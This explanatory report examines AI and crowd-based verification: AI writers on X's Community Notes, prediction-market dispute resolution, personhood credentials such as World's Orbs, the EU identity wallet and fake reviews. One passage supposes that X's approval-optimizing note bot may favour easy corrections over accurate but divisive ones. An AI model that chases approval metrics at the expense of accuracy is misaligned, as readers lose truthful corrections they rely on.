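Some contributors used automation before X officially allowed it. According to Chopra, the most prolific English-language contributor up to March 2025 was a bot-like account that had submitted more than 43,000 warnings about cryptocurrency scams. X opened the program to AI writers in mid-2025 and admitted the first in September. Anyone can build an AI writer, but it has to pass automatic tests on 50 trial notes, including checks for working links and abusive language. X then lets it propose 10 notes a day, rising to 500 if the raters, who are all still human, like its work.

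*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them, or 7.4%. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. When raters rejected an AI note, their most common complaint was that the post didn't need one, for instance because the post was a joke.

In a field test for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found the opposite gap. They built an AI writer that published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. X displayed 13% of these notes, compared with 18% of the human notes on the same posts.

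Differences in timing probably explain much of the disagreement. R Street compared AI and human notes on all kinds of posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, which are more promising targets. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, where the AI notes usually came later because the AI writer had to wait for the flags. The AI notes got a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings.

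To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Their individual ratings were also higher, by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among centrist and left-leaning raters, but by only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the problem expected to create demand for new kinds of verification.

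AI writers soon produced most of the notes users saw. Indicator reported that eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and at the time described the people behind them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. It later emerged that X itself ran the most productive bots. DiResta's *Briefing* reports that in September, six accounts belonging to X wrote 55% of all displayed notes and more than 90% of the notes proposed by AI.

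X's Community Writer, as Miller and colleagues describe it, collects posts that users have flagged, predicts which ones could get a successful note, and has two versions of Grok research and draft one. Other models then discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. In June 2026, the system drafted notes about 240,000 times, submitted notes in about 40,000 of these cases, and got one displayed in about 3,600. It also monitors ratings as they arrive and can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings.

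X's engineers argue that the community keeps control because human raters decide what appears. They have published the code for the Community Writer, which uses the same interface as everyone else's bots. DiResta answers that outsiders still don't have an equal chance under the same rules. X's engineers can use Grok and search X for free, while others have to pay, and few volunteers could afford to draft as many notes. When X's bots and another AI writer covered the same post, X's bots also proposed a note first 90% of the time.

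Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work, and say that AI writers have helped to raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86% since they arrived. X now displays 186 notes for every 100 it displayed a year earlier. If X's six accounts wrote 55% of the displayed notes in September, all other writers, including other bots, wrote only about 84 of those 186. The number of displayed notes written by humans has therefore fallen. AI may have discouraged some volunteers by writing notes before they could, but the number of volunteers had started to decline before AI arrived.

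A system that optimizes for approval also gains little from writing accurate notes that one side will reject. The Community Writer skips posts where it predicts no agreement and drops drafts it predicts will fail, so it could concentrate on easy corrections. R Street's data are some evidence against this. X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects, compared with 5.7% of human ones. The displayed AI notes may still have covered the least divisive political claims, and most of R Street's data come from before X's bots took over.

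X has also tried combining human and AI writers. Since February 2026, experienced contributors have been able to ask Grok for a draft. Others then rate the draft and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that suggestions improved the drafts, especially when they challenged the main claim. But these collaborative notes appeared less often than notes by humans or AI alone, mainly because too few people took part.

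A draft note can mislead people even if X never shows it publicly. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that cast doubt on genuine footage of a "No Kings" protest. Only some users could see the draft on X, but screenshots spread, and a US senator repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared.

### Did Grok drive the volunteers away?

The number of Community Notes written on X each month fell from nearly 120,000 in January 2025 to fewer than 60,000 in May, according to NBC News. In March, X began letting users ask the AI chatbot Grok about any post by tagging it in a reply. Someone who wants to know whether a video is real can get a quick answer from Grok, so they have less reason to request a note or write one.

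Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested this explanation. They used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project what participation would have been without it. In the three months after the launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection.

The projection depends on the period it starts from. The fall began in February, before the launch, and January's total was a peak. If activity was already returning to normal, the projection could overstate Grok's effect. Also in February, Elon Musk said without evidence that people were gaming the system, which might have put off some contributors. Renault and colleagues saw the same drop and suspected that chatbots were replacing notes, but did not claim to have shown it.

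Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts people asked Grok about and those that got notes. This suggests that the two tools do different jobs, but volunteers who enjoyed checking claims could still have switched to Grok.

The program was losing writers anyway. Indicator reports that only 29% of those who began writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all displayed notes. So the crowd was already fairly small before AI joined it, and Grok probably sped up a decline that also had other causes.

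### Manipulation and precedent

Bridging makes it harder to win by numbers alone, but Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated accounts could still make some poor notes look as if people with opposing views agreed on them. X has changed its algorithm in response.

Removing a good note can be easier than promoting a bad one. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was man-made. After a note appeared on the post, the influencer asked followers to rate it unhelpful. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour and the note disappeared, without anyone needing to create a fake account. Still, ISD found no strong evidence that foreign governments had successfully manipulated notes.

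Laprevotte proposes publishing notes by precedent. The method describes each note's ratings with eight numbers, such as how strongly each side supports the note, how strongly each side opposes it, and how many people on each side have rated it. To be published, a note must have ratings at least as good on all eight numbers as those of several notes that X has already displayed. No rejected note may match or beat it on all eight, and it must still qualify after an additional strongly negative rating.

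The rule addresses an odd feature of X's algorithm, in which an extra supportive rating can lower a note's score. It would also help notes that raters like but too few have seen. About a third of the waiting notes that Laprevotte examined had good enough ratings to appear and only needed more of them.

Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 under this rule. The rule would have published 75.4% of the notes that X displayed, a median of 0.9 hours earlier, plus 35,945 others. A representative sample of raters liked the additions about as much as the notes that only X would have published. If X displayed 9% of the notes, or about 77,000, the rule would have dropped about 19,000 of them, for a net gain of about 17,000 notes, or 22% more than X displayed.

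That would help, but it would save less than an hour of a delay that is usually more than half a day. People might also rate differently once they knew about the new rule. And because a precedent requires ratings from both sides, the rule would do little for a correction that one side refuses to accept.

### Open data, one owner

Outsiders could do this research because X publishes the program's code, notes and ratings. They can download the data, rerun the algorithm and check whether X displayed the notes that qualified based on their ratings, a level of scrutiny that few newspapers offer their readers.

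But being able to inspect the system doesn't give volunteers control over it. X sets the threshold, decides who may write, and now writes most of the visible notes itself. Volunteers who disagreed could copy the code and data, but their notes would not appear under posts on X.

Other platforms have copied the idea with less openness. Meta stopped using professional fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 and introduced notes based on X's algorithm. Laprevotte describes Meta's version as closed-source and says it publishes only 6% of proposed notes. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US election for Meta's notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that amateur note writers behaved differently from professional fact-checkers. TikTok's version, Footnotes, supplements its fact-checking program instead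 of replacing it.

Meta's switch from fact-checkers to volunteers shows that a crowd isn't necessarily more decentralized than a few experts. The fact-checkers worked for separate organizations that published their own findings and could continue without Meta. The volunteers depend on a formula that Meta runs and outsiders can't rerun. More people take part, but fewer of the judgments exist independently of the company. TikTok uses both kinds of checker but still decides how much weight each one gets.

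### How a prediction market settles a fact

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, for instance, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on the mayor's conviction trades at 60 cents, traders collectively think a conviction is about 60% likely. Buterin's proposal relies on better-informed people to trade, which moves the price toward the truth.

However, markets also face the oracle problem, because someone must rule on what happened before a contract can pay out. The price therefore reflects the ruling traders expect, which may differ from what happened. If everyone expected a corrupt judge to acquit a guilty mayor, a contract that pays out if he is convicted would trade near zero, correctly forecasting the verdict despite his guilt.

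Kalshi, a US exchange, decides outcomes itself under rules that a federal regulator oversees. Polymarket, a rival that runs on a blockchain, has mostly used a separate system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within about two hours, the outcome stands. If someone objects and the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's tokens vote on it. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the rest lose a little of their stake.

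Token voting is closer to decentralized verification than Community Notes, because no company counts the votes. But voting power depends on wealth, and nothing stops voters from also betting on the outcome. Suppose honest holders vote with tokens worth $20 million. An attacker buys slightly more than that, forces through a false ruling, and then sells the tokens at a 30% loss because confidence has fallen. The attacker loses about $6 million on the tokens, so the attack is profitable if the bets win more than that.

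A March 2025 ruling raised suspicions of this kind. A Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's minerals deal before April. It settled as "yes" although neither government had announced an agreement, and the two countries did not sign one until April 30. One large holder had reportedly cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was not what users expected but refused refunds.

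A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so other holders must have voted the same way. Some may have honestly misread the situation. Others may have guessed which side would win and joined it, because the system rewards voters for matching the majority even when it is wrong.

The second dispute was about the meaning of the word "suit." People traded more than $200 million on a contract about whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear one before July 2025. That total counts the same money each time it changed hands, so the sum at stake was much smaller. In late June, Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. The token holders ruled that he had not worn one. Everybody could see the photographs, and a record of their origin would not have settled whether the outfit was a suit.

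UMA responded in August 2025 by letting only a few dozen approved accounts propose outcomes on Polymarket, though others could still challenge those outcomes. The restriction should reduce careless proposals, but it also gives more control to whoever approves the accounts.

Another dispute arose in January 2026, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket said that the capture did not by itself count as an invasion under its contract, which infuriated bettors who had expected to win. The company's interpretation of a question can matter more than the token holders' vote on the answer.

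Markets can also pressure the reporters they rely on. In March 2026 the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian said that gamblers had threatened to kill him unless he changed a report about an Iranian missile, because a Polymarket contract depended on it. If a contract worth millions depended on the city newspaper's report about the mayor, its reporters might face bribes and threats.

| System | Who issues? | Who revokes? | Who settles disputes? | Can users leave with their records? |
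|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's Community Notes | Volunteers and AI writers, mainly X's own | Raters, or the writer by deleting the note | X's published algorithm | Partly: anyone can download the data, but X controls what appears under posts |
| Meta's notes | Volunteers | Raters, or Meta | Meta's closed algorithm | No |
| TikTok's Footnotes | Volunteers, alongside professional fact-checkers | Raters, or TikTok | TikTok | No |
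| Polymarket with UMA | Approved accounts, which propose outcomes | Anyone who posts a bond can challenge before settlement | Token holders, under rules that Polymarket writes | Partly: traders can withdraw their money but cannot appeal a ruling |
| Kalshi | Kalshi | Kalshi | Kalshi, under a federal regulator | Partly: traders can withdraw their money |

### Is it still a crowd if everyone asks the same model?

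Adding more people to a crowd helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between errors, ρ, and calculate how many independent people a crowd of n is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1 between raters, a crowd of 1,000 is only about as informative as ten independent raters. If all of them copied one chatbot, the correlation would be 1, and the crowd would be only as informative as a single rater.

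Bridging is especially vulnerable to this. Agreement between left and right is good evidence because the two sides usually make different mistakes. If raters on both sides ask Grok whether a note is correct, and Grok is wrong, they will make the same mistake. The algorithm would count their agreement as a sign of quality and display the false note, because its protection against partisan raters doesn't catch errors that both sides share.

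The danger is greater when the writer and the raters use the same model. X's bots draft their notes with Grok, so a rater who asks Grok to check a note may just get the same opinion again. Miller and colleagues report that 42% of posts with a displayed note had no proposed note from a human, so the raters were the only human check on those posts.

Nobody has measured how often raters consult a chatbot. Many probably recognize a bad source or follow the link themselves. The models also differ, and Republicans are more likely to ask Grok while Democrats are more likely to ask Perplexity, so raters who use chatbots may keep some of their diversity. But different models often draw on the same articles. R Street found that AI notes relied heavily on outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, and a mistake by one outlet could reach every model.

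Researchers could use X's public data to test whether Community Notes raters are still independent. They could look at notes on posts where Grok had publicly replied and compare the ratings made before and after its reply. If left- and right-leaning raters agreed more after Grok replied, and agreed just as much when its answer was wrong, they would no longer be independent.

Traders have more reason than token voters to resist a popular AI model, since a trader who spots its mistake can profit by betting against it. Token voters earn more by matching the majority, so if they expect most others to ask the same chatbot, their safest vote is the chatbot's answer.

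## Can identity and reputation be established without a central issuer?

X requires everyone who contributes to Community Notes to have a unique phone number, so that one person can't easily pose as many. This protection is weak because fraudsters can get virtual numbers, as Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials*. They propose a credential that proves someone is a real person without revealing their identity.

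Suppose 300 accounts on a city's online forum insist that the mayor is innocent. A resident may want to know who runs them, which is a question of identity, or only whether they belong to 300 different people. Proof of personhood can establish that without revealing anyone's name. Neither kind of proof shows that someone is honest, since the mayor's brother could provide both and still lie. To judge honesty, the resident needs each account's reputation, meaning a record of how it has behaved.

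### How a personhood credential works

The proposal has 32 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Microsoft and a16z crypto, which all have commercial interests in the subject. It requires an issuer to give each person at most one credential, which the person can use under a separate pseudonym at every service. It also requires that nobody be able to link those pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

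If the issuer relies on passports, it could work like this:

1. A resident shows the issuer a passport. The issuer checks that nobody has enrolled with that passport number, then marks the number as used.
2. The resident's phone creates a private key and a matching public key. The issuer lets the resident add the public key to a list of valid credentials, but keeps no record of whose it is.
3. When the resident joins the forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the forum that the phone holds the private key for some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
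4. The phone also combines the resident's credential with the forum's name to calculate a number called a nullifier. The forum stores it and refuses to open a second account with the same number.

The nullifier works much like a hash. The same credential and the same forum always produce the same number, but the forum can't work backward from it to the credential. The phone would produce a different number for the newspaper's comment page, so the two sites couldn't match their users. If the list has 100,000 keys, the forum learns only that the user is one of 100,000 people. It can still ban that user, who then can't return with the same credential.

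If someone loses their phone, an issuer that doesn't know which key belongs to whom can't tell which one to cancel. It could keep a record, which would be less private, or make every credential expire after a short time, which would be less convenient. It also has to avoid accidental clues about who owns a key, such as adding the key to the list one minute after somebody's appointment.

### Rented, stolen and invented people

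A credential shows that a human enrolled, but not that the same human is using it now. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge wherever people can lend their credentials without limit.

The attacker in the earlier example needs 1,000 accounts and would gain $2,000 from a false note. If the platform accepts credentials from three issuers, each person can open three accounts, so the attacker needs 334 people. Paying them $20 each would cost $6,680, which is more than the attacker would gain. Paying them $5 each would cost $1,670, and the attack would be profitable. The credential raises the price of cheating by an amount that depends on what the poorest people who can enroll would accept.

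Members of the Idena blockchain prove they are distinct people by all solving picture puzzles at the same moment. Puja Ohlhaver and colleagues found that "puppeteers" controlled large pools of accounts by paying real people, one for each account, to take the tests.

Expiry dates and regular rechecks limit the damage from theft but do less against coercion. An employer, a violent partner or a police officer can make someone unlock a phone, and the resulting proof is still valid.

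The issuer can also cheat by creating credentials for people who don't exist. Anonymity makes this hard to detect, since nobody can trace a suspicious account back to an enrollment. Outsiders could count the keys on a public list and become suspicious if there were 130,000 in a city of 100,000 people. But the mayor's staff may need only a few hundred fake keys, and outsiders would probably miss those.

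Adler and colleagues therefore want several issuers, so that people who distrust one can use another. The drawback is that each person can hold several credentials. They think a low limit is an acceptable compromise, because three accounts per person do far less harm than 100.

### World and its Orbs

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest project built to prove personhood, and was co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its Orb, a metal sphere about the size of a football, photographs a person's face and irises and turns the iris pattern into a numeric code. Tools for Humanity, the company behind it, says the Orb then deletes everything, leaving an encrypted copy on the user's phone and fragments of the code on separate computers.

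A number can be split into fragments that each reveal nothing about it. To store 42, one computer might hold 77 and another 65. They add up to 142, and dropping the hundreds gives 42, but either fragment alone could belong to any number from 0 to 99. The computers can compare a new code with the old ones without putting the fragments together.

World has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, which requires very high accuracy. If it wrongly matched one pair of people in a million, then with 18 million members almost every newcomer would seem to have enrolled before. If it wrongly matched one pair in a billion, about 1.8% of newcomers would be wrongly rejected, rising to 63% if World reached its goal of one billion members. These error rates are hypothetical. Irises suit a registry of this size better than faces because they are more distinctive.

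Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that about 17.9 million people had signed up for World by April 2026, only about 1.1 million of them in North America. The 17.9 million probably counts only people whose eyes World's Orb has scanned, because a year earlier World already had 26.1 million IDs but only 12.35 million verified people, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*.

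On that reading, membership grew by 45% in a year, but fewer people joined each month than before. Adler and colleagues give 6 million sign-ups for July 2024, and Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks* gives 10 million for January 2025. World added roughly 700,000 people a month until April 2025 and fewer than 500,000 a month over the following year.

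Much of the legal trouble concerns payment. World has given its cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who agree to a scan. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, lists the results:

- In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive."
- In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had used tokens to induce consent.
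- In October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion and told it to stop.

Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also intervened, although some countries have since lifted their restrictions.

World now sells to employers. In October 2026 it released a tool for Zoom that compares three images of a participant: the Orb's photograph, a live selfie and frames from the call. If they match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's video. This could have stopped the Hong Kong fraud, since a deepfake of a colleague would not match the criminal's own Orb photograph. However, the badge stays on the account for 24 hours after a check by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days, so someone who takes over the account during that time might get the badge too.

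World offers to put Orbs in clients' offices. That raises the question of consent again, because some employees may find it as hard to refuse their boss as other people found it to refuse free tokens.

World (2025) describes itself as "designed to be owned by everyone." It has published much of the Orb's design, and Fortune (2025) reports plans for self-service Orbs at large retailers. More Orbs would make enrollment easier, but people would still enroll in one registry under one project's rules. Each service can still choose whether to require an Orb scan, a government document or just a selfie.

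### Networks of people who vouch

Proof of Humanity tries to establish identity without a central issuer. An applicant posts a video, puts down a deposit and finds an existing member to vouch for them. Anyone can challenge the application, for instance because the applicant is already in the registry, and a successful challenger takes the deposit. Kleros, an online court, settles the dispute. Its jurors qualify by staking tokens, and those who stake more are more likely to be chosen, which gives wealthier people more influence over disputed entries in a registry meant to list each person once.

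BrightID requires no name, document or public video. People connect by scanning codes on each other's phones, and software searches the resulting network for groups that look fake. The search has to start from accounts that somebody has chosen to trust.

A basic weakness of such networks, according to Adler and colleagues, is that friends can confirm that someone exists but not that the person has enrolled only once. Someone known at work and at a climbing club could get a credential from each group if the groups never meet. AI adds another weakness by making it easier to fake a live-looking video of a stranger, which still took skill when both networks began.

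These networks have avoided most of World's legal problems because no company pays people for scans. But their public videos reduce users' privacy and could be hard to reconcile with European rights to have personal data erased.

Identity systems without a central issuer have stayed small. The available figures are old, but Adler and colleagues cite about 17,000 members for Proof of Humanity in 2022 and several thousand for Idena. Even if Proof of Humanity has since grown tenfold, it has less than 1% as many members as World. PGP's web of trust never grew large either.

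### The European wallet

The European Union has taken the opposite approach. Its law gives each member state until December 24, 2026 to offer a Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for official documents such as identity cards, driving licenses and diplomas. The wallet will be optional for citizens. By mid-September only three countries had delivered a wallet, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official saying that practically no country will be on time, partly because the European Commission is still working on the certification rules.

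The wallet's main privacy protection is selective disclosure, which lets someone prove one fact from a document and keep the rest hidden. In the basic method, the state hashes each fact together with a random number and signs the list of hashes. To prove she is over 18, a user reveals only that fact and its random number. The shop recalculates the hash and checks that it is on the signed list. Without the random numbers, a shop could also discover her date of birth by hashing each of the about 36,500 dates in the last century and looking for a match on the list.

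This hides her birthday, but the signed list is the same every time, so two shops could compare copies and realize they had the same customer. The state can fix that by issuing many versions of the list, each for a single use. But the state could still recognize its own signatures if a shop handed them over, which would fail the standard that Adler and colleagues set. In 2024 a group of cryptographers urged the EU to use zero-knowledge methods instead. Digital rights groups still say the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

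The wallet is federated across the EU, because 27 states issue documents under common rules, but it is much more centralized for any one citizen. For example, a Latvian whose government refuses to issue an identity card can't get one from Portugal.

Private apps also need the state's permission. The identity company Yoti withdrew its app from new Spanish users after a €950,000 fine over biometric data (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). Existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates.

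### Ratings and the price of a fake review

Strangers have long relied on reputation to trade in online marketplaces. In an experiment on eBay, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an experienced postcard dealer sell matched goods under an established name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more for the goods sold under the established name.

AI makes it easier to counterfeit such a record. When the researcher Balázs Kovács asked people to tell restaurant reviews written by humans from those written by GPT-4, a 2023 AI model, they were right only about half the time. In 2024 the Transparency Company, which looks for fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It judged nearly 14% likely to be fake, and was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million, about 3% of the total. Most of the suspected fakes therefore showed no clear sign of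 AI, although detectors miss some AI text. The share written by AI has probably risen since.

The writing was never the only cost. Suppose a plumber has 10 honest reviews that average 3.5 stars and wants an average of 4.5. The plumber needs 20 fake five-star reviews:

(10 × 3.5 + 20 × 5) / (10 + 20) = 4.5

A plumber with 1,000 honest reviews would need 2,000. Fakes are therefore most useful to newcomers.

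If a site lets anyone post, AI can supply those 20 reviews for almost nothing. If it accepts reviews only from customers, someone still has to buy something 20 times. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio documented how Amazon sellers arrange such purchases by recruiting reviewers in Facebook groups and refunding what they spend. AI saves these sellers very little. Personhood credentials would stop one person from reviewing the same plumber 20 times, but 20 people could still sell one review each.

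The marketplace decides which reviews to delete, but its motives are mixed because good ratings help it sell. Governments have begun to regulate both fake reviews and the sites that publish them. A US rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and since April 2025 British law has required sites to take reasonable steps against them.

### Bluesky's chosen verifiers

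Since April 2025, the social network Bluesky has given blue checks to some well-known accounts to confirm their identities, and has let selected organizations, such as The New York Times, give them to others. Readers can tap a check to see who granted it.

Any account can publish a statement vouching for another, but Bluesky's app shows a check only if the statement comes from a verifier Bluesky has accepted. Another company could build an app for the same network with a different list of verifiers. As with the trust lists behind signed photographs, the system is open to competitors in principle, but most people will see whatever the main app shows.

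Bluesky also lets people use a website address as their username. If a reporter's username ends in the city newspaper's address, readers know that whoever controls the newspaper's site has approved the account. By April 2025, more than 270,000 accounts were linked to a website. Bluesky doesn't have to approve these usernames, but the system depends on the companies that register web addresses, and it doesn't help a waiter who has no website.

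| System | Who issues? | Who revokes? | Who settles disputes? | Can users leave with their records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | World, through its Orbs | World | World, or courts and privacy regulators | Partly: the images stay on the user's phone, but other issuers need not accept them |
| Proof of Humanity | Members, by vouching | Jurors, after a challenge | Jurors who stake tokens | Partly: anyone can copy the public registry, but services must accept the copy |
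| BrightID | Users, by connecting | Whoever runs the analysis | Whoever runs the analysis | Partly: a new network would have to accept the old connections |
| EU wallet | States and bodies they approve | Whoever issued the document | National authorities and courts | Partly: users may change apps, but not the state behind their identity |
| Marketplace ratings | Customers | The marketplace | The marketplace | No |
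| Bluesky checks | Bluesky and its chosen verifiers | The verifier, or Bluesky | Bluesky | Partly: accounts can move, but another app may use a different list |

### Can a reputation move?

In 1999 Amazon let sellers on its new auction site import their eBay ratings. eBay protested that the ratings belonged to it, and Amazon stopped. A seller with ten years of good reviews still usually starts from zero on a rival site, which gives the first marketplace power over the seller.

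Moving a record between services also conflicts with the privacy that personhood credentials offer. If each service knows a person under a different pseudonym, no service can see what the person did elsewhere. A zero-knowledge proof could address this by letting someone show, for example, that they have at least 500 ratings averaging 4.8 on another site, without revealing the account.

But people would transfer only their good records. A seller banned from one marketplace for fraud would arrive at the next as an ordinary newcomer. Marketplaces could share a list of banned people, but they would need someone to own it, someone to hear appeals and a way to link each person's pseudonyms. Without a shared list, new sites would have to keep making newcomers earn trust, much as Friedman and Resnick's model predicts when pseudonyms are easy to replace. Within a single site, a personhood credential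 does make a bad reputation harder to escape, because a banned seller can't simply open another account.

Even an honest record may not mean much outside the setting where it was earned. Five hundred satisfied postcard buyers are weak evidence that the seller would be a reliable witness to a bribe.

### Anonymity and people without papers

Civil-liberties groups object that a harmless-looking proof of humanity could end online anonymity and exclude people. About 850 million people, roughly one in ten worldwide, have no official identity document. People who have one may still keep quiet if they believe their posts can be traced to them, even if the cryptography prevents it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They add that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials, and that readers might dismiss anyone who hasn't verified their humanity.

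Supporters reply that selective disclosure reveals less than the alternatives. Some sites now ask for a photograph of a passport, which shows the visitor's name, birthday and face. For those sites, a good credential would be a clear improvement because it would reveal only that the visitor is a person, or is over 18.

This argument is less convincing for sites that ask for no proof today. Few forums demand passports, because they would lose most of their members. If the proof took one tap, many more might require it, and a person without a credential would lose access to all of them. Only law or competition can limit how many sites ask, although cryptography can limit what each site learns. India's Supreme Court set such a legal limit when it ruled that banks could not require people to supply their Aadhaar number, from the national biometric identity system, to open an account.

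Iris scans could reach people without identity documents, since nearly everyone has an iris, though many privacy groups oppose biometrics most. A system that accepted documents, scans or vouching would exclude fewer people than any one of these methods, but it would let some people enroll more than once.

### What is driving the growth

World is growing fastest of the three routes, as far as anyone can measure, and vouching networks are far behind. The European wallet could pass World soon after launch, since it would need only about 4% of the EU's population to reach 18 million users.

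Age checks are probably growing faster than any of them. When Britain began enforcing age checks for pornography sites in July 2025, the age-check industry's trade body reported about five million extra checks a day. World was adding roughly 16,000 people a day. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one person can take many age checks and the first days were unusual, but the gap is very large. Private companies carry out most of these checks because the law requires them. Australia barred children under 16 from social media accounts in December 2025. France has not introduced a similar ban for under-15s "for now," according to Privacy Laws & Business' *International Report October 2026* (2026).

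Distrust of AI content explains little of this. Age checks come from concern for children, and the European Commission proposed its digital identity wallet in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

AI matters more for World, but mainly because of fraud. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes World's new banking tools as a defense against fraud, and the Zoom badge has the same purpose. A company that fears losing $25 million on a fake video call has a good reason to buy such a product even if its staff trust the news as much as ever. Dating apps and ticket sellers want to keep out bots.

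It isn't clear how many companies will pay. Torpey reports that no bank had been named as a customer in October, and that some early partners in the Zoom product, or their crypto arms, had also bought World's tokens. One of those partners, the investment firm Pantera Capital, led July's sale, according to Dina (2026) in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*. These partners' adoption of the product is weak evidence of independent demand. World also offered tokens to many of its individual members, which gave them a simpler reason to join than fraud or distrust.
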